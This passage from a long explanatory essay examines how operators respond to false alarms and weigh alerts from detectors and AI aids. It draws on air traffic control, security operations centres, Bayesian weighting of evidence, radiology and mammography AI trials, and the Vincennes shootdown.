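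Making each check take about 14 seconds hardly changed this, but adding a third task did. Participants for whom 10% of alarms were correct then ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. This suggests that in a control room with many false alarms, access to the data is not enough if the operator has no time to look at it.

### How much ignoring is too much

Being able to check an alert changes when it is reasonable to ignore it. The earlier rule compared *pM*, the average loss from ignoring an alert, with (1 − *p*)*F*, the average loss from acting on it. Checking is a third option with its own loss, *C*, which includes the effect of delaying other work. If the check shows in time whether the alert is correct, ignoring the alert is the best choice only when *pM* is the smallest of the three losses.

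At the 9% PPV from the worked example, ignoring an alarm is justified only if missing a real event would be less than about 11 times as bad as having to check, and less than about 10 times as bad as responding needlessly. A printer's low-toner warning might meet both conditions, but a gas leak warning would not, even though ten in eleven would be false. To justify ignoring a gas leak warning, the operator would need further evidence that it was false.

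Heavy workload raises *C*, because each check takes time from other important work. Some of the ignoring in the last of those experiments was therefore a sensible response to being busy. Ignoring alerts becomes excessive when the operator has time to check and a missed event would be far worse than the time lost, or when the operator keeps ignoring them after the original reason has gone. For example, if engineers raise the threshold and the PPV goes from 9% to 49%, operators who no longer look into alerts may keep acting as if only one in eleven were real, when about half now are.

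### Whether false alarms weaken trust in silence

In the experiment with red and green cues described earlier, unreliable red cues led participants to stop using reliable green ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) also found that false alarms can reduce people's trust in an alarm system when it is silent. According to Wiczorek and Meyer's (2016) *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, false alarms in that study lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance.

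If this holds generally, frequent false alarms lead operators to respond less to alerts and to spend time watching for events the detector would have caught.

There are two main explanations for why false alarms can make people rely less on a system's silence. False alarms may be so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system, or people, who hate to miss an event, may stop relying on silence at the first sign of doubt. Wiczorek and Meyer tested how the effect depends on risk. Seventy-two students saw an image of nine digits for one second, received a cue about whether it contained a 3, and could give up two points to see it again. Half were told that the task was cancer screening and half that they were sorting two kinds of tissue. With a cue prone to false alarms, the cancer group often looked again after both kinds of cue, and the tissue group did so much less often. Even when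 both kinds of cue were right 80% of the time, participants looked again more often after "no target", which favours the second explanation. This evidence is tentative because participants may also have found it harder to feel sure about images without a 3.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, every participant trusted the green light as long as at least 86% of green lights were correct, however many alarms were false. But their design could have hidden such an effect. They lowered the share of alarms that were correct by making events rarer. This also made green lights more likely to be correct, so the participants with the most false alarms had the best reason to rely on the green light.

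### Evidence that misses cost more

Wickens and Colcombe reached a conclusion more favourable to false alarms in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots kept a drifting cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. For the first 12 pilots, the alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. For another 12, the experimenters lowered the alert threshold so that false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one.

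The second group did better at both tasks. Their sensitivity (d′) in telling conflicts from harmless traffic was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first group, and their average tracking error was about a tenth lower. But they took up to a second longer to respond under some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect. They probably tracked better because they expected few misses and could ignore the traffic display until it alerted them.

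Wickens and Colcombe call the first system "miss-prone", but it erred equally often in both directions, so the comparison is between a balanced detector and one prone to false alarms. The gain in sensitivity is also too large for the small difference between the two alerts to explain, and they admit that it remains partly unexplained.

More important for rare events, about half of the aircraft in the experiment were on conflicting courses, so changing the threshold lowered the PPV only from about 78% to about 70%. If one aircraft in 1,000 had been a threat, an alert at the second threshold would have been right about once in 445 times. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to such settings. It supports accepting some extra false alarms when most alerts are still correct, but it doesn't show what happens when hardly any are.

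### Alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with two such alerts. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are about to come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning indicates that one is too close to the ground or an obstacle. In 2006 the NTSB wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, about 11 accidents that had raised concern about these systems. Ten were apparently flights into terrain under the pilot's control, and one was a midair collision. The aviation news outlet AIN (2006) reported that in several of the accidents the software gave timely warnings, "but controllers did not provide appropriate safety alerts" to the pilots. In one, a Learjet hit mountainous terrain in October 2004, killing all five people aboard. In other cases the software was at fault.

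Accidents can't show how often controllers pass over an alert, because nobody investigates the cases where doing so caused no harm. After incidents of this kind, FAA managers commissioned a study of ordinary traffic. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), matched radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. It counted a response whenever a controller spoke to a pilot or another controller about the situation, before or after the alert.

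| | No response, high-altitude centres | No response, airport-area facilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict alerts** | 62% | 44% |
| **Altitude warnings** | 91% | 61% |

The controllers' silence in these cases never led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. They often had good reasons for saying nothing. At the high-altitude centres, about half of the aircraft in conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights, many with paths arranged in advance. Nearly a third of the conflict alerts there lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have ended them. Controllers did respond to 394 aircraft in conflict alerts, and for 67% of these they responded before the alert sounded.

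Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, counting those that nobody answered and those that came after the controller had already acted. In most of these cases, the controller already knew about the situation or could see that it would resolve itself. The software had applied its rule correctly, so these were not false alarms in the usual sense. Such alerts still interrupt controllers and, the researchers argue, may have dulled their responses before the earlier accidents.

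That argument can't be tested with these data, because the researchers found no operational errors in the larger sample they worked from (1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings) and so had no case in which ignoring an alert did harm. The paper also compares its figure with a rule of thumb, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, that people do better without an alert that is less than 70% reliable. That rule concerns how often a detector is right overall, including when it gives no alert. The detector in the worked example is right in 99% of cases, even though ten of its eleven alerts are false.

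In a later analysis, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked directly for the cry-wolf effect. They examined 495 conflict alerts from high-altitude centres and judged 45% of them false, with the share at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts did not miss more of the true alerts or respond to them later, which would have suggested that false alarms lead to neglect. They did leave more alerts unanswered overall, but the additional unanswered alerts were not true ones.

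This is probably the best field evidence that people can tolerate many false alarms without under-trusting the detector. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar and often see a conflict coming, so they rarely have to decide on the strength of the alert alone. The result may not apply to a detector that reveals something the operator can't otherwise see, or to one with a much worse record. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African airspace where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, which left controllers only two genuine alerts to learn from.

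The collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025 shows how hard it is to identify the cry-wolf effect after an accident. An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided, killing all 67 people aboard (NTSB, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, 2026). A conflict alert was active, and NTSB investigators concluded that the controller should have issued a safety alert, which might have allowed the crews to avoid the collision. Conflict alerts were common that evening, with nine audible in the tower's transmissions during the last 18 minutes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*.

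Frequent alerts could have made this one easier to pass over. But the controller did respond to the danger, telling the helicopter to "pass behind" the jet, according to The Washington Times (2026). The NTSB's probable-cause finding links the missing safety alerts to the lack of a process for managing risks as they arose and to high workload, because one person was handling both helicopters and local airport traffic. This is better evidence that the controller was overloaded than that the controller distrusted the detector.

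### Security alerts and the Target breach

Attacks on computer networks are rare compared with the ordinary activity that resembles them. Analysts in security operations centres sort one from the other, using tools that raise alerts and software that combines related alerts into alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven such centres, mostly in Britain. The title comes from an analyst who put the share of false alarms at 99%, adding that "we still have to look at them". In the survey, one respondent reported finding a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. These figures are recollections from a small, non-random sample, but they suggest how widely the PPV can vary between workplaces.

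Many of these false alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool had found exactly what its rule described but the activity was legitimate. For example, a retailer of folding tables set off an alarm whenever it sold a "drop table", because the same words are a command that deletes a table from a database. A tool can therefore have a very high PPV for matching its rules and a very low one for finding attacks. This distinction may help explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem, while other researchers assumed they did.

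Analysts can add to the false alarms themselves. Some centres monitor networks for outside customers, and interviewees described colleagues who were afraid not to pass on a suspicious alarm. The customer's staff then receive alarms that have passed through two detectors in a row, a tool and a nervous analyst, both with low thresholds.

Analysts can receive more alerts than they have time to check. Some survey respondents worked in centres that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. Twenty analysts who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than six seconds for each alert. Centres with that many alerts have to combine them and filter them by severity, and ignoring a low-ranked alert may be reasonable.

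In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Months earlier, the company had installed a $1.6 million malware detector made by FireEye. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the tool detected the attackers' malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

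Disabling automatic deletion is common, and a low PPV can justify it. If 99 in 100 alarms are false, automatic deletion might remove 99 legitimate files, some of them essential to a business, for every malicious one. But the same figures strongly support having someone investigate a high-risk alarm, especially once another team has singled it out. Ignoring it would have made sense only if a breach cost less than 100 times as much as an investigation. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. As at Marshall, a single incident can't show whether the cause was distrust, workload or a failure to follow up.

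## Weighing an alert against one's own judgement

Most operators have evidence besides the alert, such as a radar picture or a scan, and some idea of how often trouble occurs. How much the alert should change their minds depends on all of this together. Probability theory gives an exact answer, which researchers can compare with what people do.

### How an ideal operator combines the evidence

The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which earlier turned the odds of an event into the odds that an alert is correct, is an example of a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the event is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. The operator's own observation has such a ratio too, and an ideal operator multiplies by both:

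odds after the alert = odds beforehand × ratio of own observation × ratio of the alert

The formula holds only if the operator's observation and the alert are independent given the truth. For example, the detector must be equally likely to catch a real leak whether or not the operator notices it. When there is no leak, the detector must be equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the operator mistakenly thinks there is one.

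Suppose one case in ten is a real leak, so the odds of a leak start at 1 to 9. The operator looks at the pressure readings, finds them fairly normal, and halves the odds to 1 to 18. Then the detector alerts. Its hit rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%, so the alert multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18. The odds are now even, and the probability of a leak is 50%.

In this scheme, under-trust means giving the logarithm of the alert's ratio a weight below 1. This is the same as raising the ratio to the power of that weight, so a weight of one half reduces a ratio of 18 to its square root, about 4.2.

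| Weight on the alert | Ratio the operator in effect uses | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 8.7 | 33% |
| 1 | 18 | 50% |

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is the better choice when the probability that the alert is correct is above 20%. An operator who gives the alert half weight estimates that probability at 19% and rejects the alert, although the average loss from rejecting it is four times the average loss from acting. Operators act on the alert only if they give it a weight above about 0.52. An operator with a weight of 0.55 would therefore act on every alert of this kind, while one who trusts the detector only slightly less, with a weight of 0.50, would reject them all.

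An operator who gives the alert its full weight could also arrive at 19% by overrating their own check of the pressure readings. This would happen if they believed that normal readings divide the odds by about eight, when such readings only halve them. Nobody could tell from the rejection alone whether the operator distrusted the detector or had too much confidence in their own check.

### Experiments with a known ideal

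In a laboratory, researchers can estimate how much weight people give an aid, because they know exactly how accurate it is and can measure how well each person does without it. Bartlett and McCarley, whose 93%-accurate aids came up earlier, ran three such experiments with 113 people at Flinders University in South Australia. Participants looked at squares of random blue and orange dots, in which each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, and named the dominant colour. They did 100 trials alone and 100 in which the aid gave its answer before the image appeared. The experimenters told them how accurate the aid was, let them practise with it, and told them after every trial whether they were right.

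When orange is treated as the target, participants working alone had hit rates of 82–83% and false alarm rates of 13–14%. With the aid, their hit rates rose to 89–90% and their false alarm rates fell to 8–10%. The aid alone would have had a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 7%, so participants would have done better by always following it. Their gain in sensitivity (d′) was a little under half of what ideal use of the aid's answers would have produced.

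The shortfall can be expressed as the weight a person gives the aid. Someone doing this task needs a cutoff for how orange the image must look before they answer "orange", and should lower it when the aid has said "orange". *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study, gives the ideal cutoff as log((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*, where *p* is the probability of orange given the aid's answer and *d′* is the person's own sensitivity. Since the two colours were equally common, the size of that logarithm is the logarithm of the aid's ratio. A person who moves the cutoff half as far as the ideal is therefore giving the aid half weight. Bartlett and McCarley's participants moved it about 45% of the ideal distance after "orange" and 50% after "blue". At half weight, an answer that justified 93% confidence would have produced about 78% confidence.

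One other account fitted the data equally well: each person deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. This would require the shares to be spread evenly across people, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it more plausible that people shared a tendency to adjust too little, and Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work as pointing to the same "sluggish" adjustment.

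It isn't clear how to make people adjust more. In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but participants did no better than those who saw only the colour. Adding a points score also made little difference. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the basic finding with a task closer to a real job, so the finding does not depend on coloured dots.

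The shortfall also grows as the aid improves. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People came closest to ideal performance with poor aids, but only because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it, as the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) points out. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which an aid can help most.

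Giving every aid half its proper weight would produce part of this pattern. If both outcomes were equally common, a person's odds would be too low by a factor of 1.2 for the 60% aid and 4.9 for the 96% aid. When operators' results barely improve after a detector is upgraded, the same effect may be the reason.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants were mostly young adults in a 45-minute session with little at stake. But the task had an advantage over real work, because the computer generated the aid's errors separately from the images. The aid's answer was therefore always new evidence, and no participant had a good reason to discount it.

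### Radiologists with AI predictions

A radiologist's position is harder to judge, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same scan. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, mostly recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The paper's latest version is from 12 August 2026, and earlier versions date back to 2023.

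The radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each medical condition. The radiologists set their own probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored these answers against the pooled judgement of five chest specialists at another hospital.

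To compare accuracy, they used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with the condition receives a higher score than a patient without it. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader has an AUC of 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88.

The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve when they saw the predictions. The average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored the predictions. They also took about 4% longer, or roughly seven seconds on a reading of just under three minutes. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

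The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. The second result is odd because extra information should not, on average, hurt anyone who uses it properly.

To explain it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds formula with two weights, *b* on the AI's evidence and *d* on the radiologist's own:

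log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from own evidence

They call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias when *b* is larger. In the model that fitted best, *d* was close to 1 and radiologists neglected the AI. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Neglect alone could not have made them worse, because a radiologist who gives good advice half weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

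### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises the probability to 40%, or odds of 6 to 9, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6. The AI also gives 40%. If the radiologist treats this as separate evidence with its own ratio of 6, the odds become 36 to 9, or a probability of 80%. But if the AI's prediction was based only on the same shadow, it added no information, and the probability should stay at 40%.

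Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. Because of it, a weight below 1 is not always a mistake. Had the radiologist given the AI's prediction half weight, the answer would have been 62%, still too high but closer. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI fully would make the answer less accurate. The same goes for an operator who has already seen the pressure drop that set off a leak alarm. Only the information an alert adds to what the person already knows deserves full weight, and that can be far less than the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate suggest.

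The radiology result supports a narrower claim than the dot experiments do. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own and misjudged how much of it was new. These findings held when the researchers built the reference standard differently and when they paid some participants for accuracy. The standard, a consensus of specialists, could still be wrong about individual patients. The specialists also had clinical histories that the AI never saw, which should, if anything, have counted against the AI.

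Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

### What the operator knows and the detector does not

The clinical histories are also the best argument for letting people overrule a machine. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. An AI given only the image cannot use this information. The statistical combination that beat the AI alone used estimates from radiologists who had seen the history.

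People therefore need to override the detector selectively, but they may not do this well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each about the same weight whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

In the leak detector example, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the alert's ratio is 18. If the operator hasn't checked the pressure readings, the alert should raise the probability of a leak to 67% on an ordinary day. On another day, the operator knows that a maintenance crew is testing the sensors and would have set off the alert whether or not there was a leak, so the probability should stay at 10%. An operator who gives the alert half weight on both days arrives at 32% each time, which is far too low on the ordinary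 day and far too high during the test. This operator's trust might still look about right when averaged over many alerts.

Private information probably can't explain all the rejections in hospitals. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed a great deal, what the radiologists knew about each case can't fully explain this gap.

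Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% of flagged embolisms at first and 12% by the second year, while patient mortality did not change. This apparent growth in trust could mean that they had learned which flags to believe, or that they had got used to agreeing.

### Confidence in one's own reading

The worked example does not show whether people distrust the machine or overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people using AI to check facts and found that both contributed, but that overconfidence in their own evidence mattered more. People thought their own information was more precise than it was, which made them less likely to follow the AI even when its confidence was high.

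Radiologists' answers at the end of the chest X-ray experiment fit this explanation. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. Most of those who underweighted its predictions apparently had a decent opinion of it.

People underweight aids even when they have no first answer to defend. In the dot experiments, the aid gave its answer first. Among the radiologists, AI assistance had similar effects on those who had just read the same X-ray without it and on those who were seeing the patient for the first time. Commitment to a first answer may well explain some of the West Point cadets' rejections of correct advice, though.

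Telling operators that a detector is right 93% of the time will do little if they already believe it. They may need to find out how often they themselves are right, which few workplaces record.

### Blame and liability

An operator can also weigh an alert correctly and still reject it. In the example with even odds, acting was the right choice because a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm for the company and the public. The operator may face different consequences. Managers might blame the operator personally for every needless shutdown but spread the blame for a missed leak across the whole shift. If that makes a needless shutdown twice as bad for the operator as a miss, acting makes sense for them only when the probability of a leak is above 67%. They would reject the alert at 50%, and better information about the detector would not change their decision.

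Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, uses a theoretical model to examine how liability might affect doctors' reliance on AI. In the model, a doctor can confirm an AI's diagnosis in five minutes, with 90% accuracy, or make an independent one in ten minutes, with 95% accuracy. Each error costs 2,000 units of money, so the independent diagnosis avoids an average loss of 100 per patient. The extra effort costs the doctor 60. A doctor who bears less than 60% of the cost of errors will therefore confirm the AI's diagnosis, and one who bears more will make an independent one. If errors cost twice as much, the threshold falls to 30%.

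Xiao's numbers are illustrative and assume that the doctor is more accurate than the AI. Under that assumption, switching to independent diagnosis is good for patients and is not under-trust. If the AI were more accurate, penalizing doctors for errors in this model would only give them another reason to follow it.

Liability leads people to reject alerts without good reason when the penalty for an error depends on how it was made. A doctor might expect a court to forgive an honest misreading but not a wrong diagnosis copied from a computer, or might expect the reverse. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to accept a detector's alerts as well as to reject them. A warship captain who expects an attack, for example, may fear the consequences of holding fire more than those of shooting.

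### What the Vincennes crew had in front of them

USS Vincennes had accurate data about Iran Air Flight 655 when it shot the airliner down on 3 July 1988. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's recollections. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and was transmitting the identification code that the airport tower had given it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside the corridor.

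The ship's AEGIS combat system tracked the contact's position, speed and altitude, and people had to decide what the contact was. Crowe wrote that AEGIS was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Accounts that credit it with identifying a civilian aircraft go further than the inquiry did. The crew passed over a correct altitude reading, rather than rejecting an alert or an automated classification of the aircraft as harmless.

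Their mistaken belief began with a different reading, when an identification console briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had to adjust the console's range by hand to keep it pointed at the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield that Flight 655 had just left. The code never reappeared, but the air-defence team remained convinced that they were tracking an F-14. They had reasons to expect one, since Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airfield, intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. In terms of the formula, the crew started with high odds of an attack, gave too much weight to a doubtful machine reading, and gave no weight to a reliable one.

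As the aircraft approached, the sailor who relayed tactical information repeatedly called out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of one story rejects or misperceives data that contradict it.

The captain's chief adviser on air defence did not check the altitude shown on the console directly in front of him. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This testimony is the closest the US Department of Defense inquiry comes to evidence that someone preferred human reports to a machine's. But the effect of any such preference is hard to separate from that of time pressure, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision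 to fire.

Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the ship's voice circuit, their agreement added almost no evidence, just as the AI's prediction added none when it was based on a shadow the radiologist had already seen.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the altitude error decided the outcome. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this information alone would have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. In effect, they disagreed about the likelihood ratio of a climb. If Crowe was right, the crew could have given the correct altitude its full weight and still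 fired.

The captain had little chance to weigh it himself, because he relied on his officers to read the consoles and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on those screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

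## When radiologists know that the flag came from AI

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave an AI, but not whether they would have given a colleague's opinion more. Breast screening allows something closer to that comparison, because panels of radiologists judge thousands of suspicious images, some flagged by a colleague and some only by software. Later tests show which of the women they called back had cancer.

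### From a flag to a recall

A screening examination normally consists of four mammograms (breast X-rays), two of each breast. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every examination independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany. If either reader finds something suspicious, at least the two readers and a head radiologist discuss the images in a consensus conference. If they still find the images suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. Some recalled women then have a biopsy. British programmes call the joint decision arbitration, and some centres use it only when the two readers disagree.

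A flag is one reader's opinion that an examination is suspicious, and the panel rejects it by deciding not to recall the woman. Panels have to reject most flags, because only about 6 in 1,000 women in the German study had cancer. But a woman whose flag is rejected has no biopsy, so nobody learns at the time whether the flag was correct. If the flag was correct, the cancer may cause symptoms before the next screening round, which makes it an interval cancer, or the next round may detect it.

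### More recalls for colleagues, more cancers for the AI

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI detector from the company Lunit each read every examination independently. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports how the consensus panel handled flags from each combination of readers. The trial enrolled 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022, and 5,489 of their examinations went to the panel.

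| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found (share of recalled) | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI only** | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| **One radiologist only** | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| **AI and one radiologist** | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| **Two radiologists, not the AI** | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
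| **All three** | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

The panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI alone. Multiplying the two rates for each group gives about 0.5 cancers found per 100 flags from one radiologist and about 1.0 per 100 flags from the AI alone.

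The 22% would be weak evidence by itself, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious examinations will find cancer in a large share of them. Suppose two batches of 1,000 flagged examinations each contain 12 cancers. If the panel recalls the 50 most suspicious examinations from the first batch and finds 9 cancers, the yield is 18%. If it recalls the 150 most suspicious from the second and finds 11, the yield is about 7%, even though the flags in both batches were equally good.

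The AI's flags probably included more cancers, because the panel found more cancers from fewer recalls. Stricter selection can't explain this, since recalling fewer women from the same batch can only reduce the number found. The counts are small, though, and a gap as wide as 19 to 9 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gap is also narrower for invasive cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives yields of 13% and 3.07% for these, or about 11 cancers against 8. The rest were in situ, meaning that they had not grown into the surrounding tissue, and some never do.

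Examinations with two flags provide stronger evidence. When one radiologist had flagged an examination, the panel recalled the woman 57% of the time if the other radiologist agreed and 39% if only the AI agreed. The two groups were almost the same size, but the panel found 61 cancers where the AI agreed and 9 where the other radiologist agreed. If the groups contained equally many cancers, at least 52 of the 269 women whom the panel did not recall after two radiologists' flags must have had cancer. That would be 19% of them, compared with 2.5% of the women in the same group whom the panel thought suspicious enough to recall. The panel therefore very likely gave too little weight to the AI's agreement or too much to a colleague's agreement.

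Factors other than distrust of AI could explain this. When only the AI flagged an examination, both radiologists had already read it as normal, which is some evidence against cancer. The panel may also have been unable to see what had triggered the AI's flag. The trial's researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that the images may contain signs "less obvious for a radiologist". Where the original readers sit on the panel, as they do in Germany, a radiologist who flagged the examination can point to the suspicious spot and argue for a recall.

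### Following the women who were not recalled

The panel decided against recalling 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. All of those decisions were correct if none of the women had cancer, but if 1% did, the panel missed 18 cancers, nearly as many as it found through such flags. The trial's researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed, but they had apparently not published the results by early December 2026.

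Some rejected flags are correct, even when they come from human readers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a study of Norway's screening programme, found that women whose examinations a panel had discussed and dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whose examinations both readers had judged normal.

The closest study to the missing Swedish follow-up is *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It used old mammograms from 45,602 women screened at two London centres. Records showed which of the women had developed cancer over the next 39 months. The study compared the original readings by two humans with readings in which an AI from Google replaced the second human. Twenty-two specialists,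 working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. They could see which opinions came from the AI, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

The records included 371 cancers that were found only after the original screening, as interval cancers or in the next round. With two human readers, at least one reader had flagged 14% of these at the original screening. With the AI as second reader, the figure was 33%, so the AI could have helped find many of them earlier. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The arbitrators discarded 59% of the correct flags when both readers were human and 75% when the second reader was the AI, leaving 6% and 8% of the cancers flagged.

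In total, the arbitrators overruled 93 AI flags on women who had cancer or later developed it. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags, so about 96% of their rejections were right. But for the cancers that came to light later, they hardly distinguished correct flags from false ones. They rejected 80 of the AI's roughly 105 flags on those cancers, or about 76%, compared with 74% of the false flags. This is partly because a cancer counts as an interval or next-round cancer only if the original screening failed to find it, so the group consists of cancers that people find hard to see.

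Where the AI placed its marks also matters. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84, the AI had marked only other places. These women did have cancer, but an arbitrator who looked at the marked places and saw nothing had good reason to reject the flag. The clearest rejections of a correct flag are the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer.

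Arbitrators often had the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. Warren and colleagues suggest that some arbitrators rejected flags because the breast looked unchanged, which would mean the earlier images misled them in these cases.

Of the 21 arbitrators who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. The gap between 59% and 75% may therefore include some bias against the AI, but the misplaced marks could account for much of it.

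### The German safety net

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Its AI, from Vara, included a "safety net". The radiologist first read the examination without seeing any marks. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and showed where to look. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

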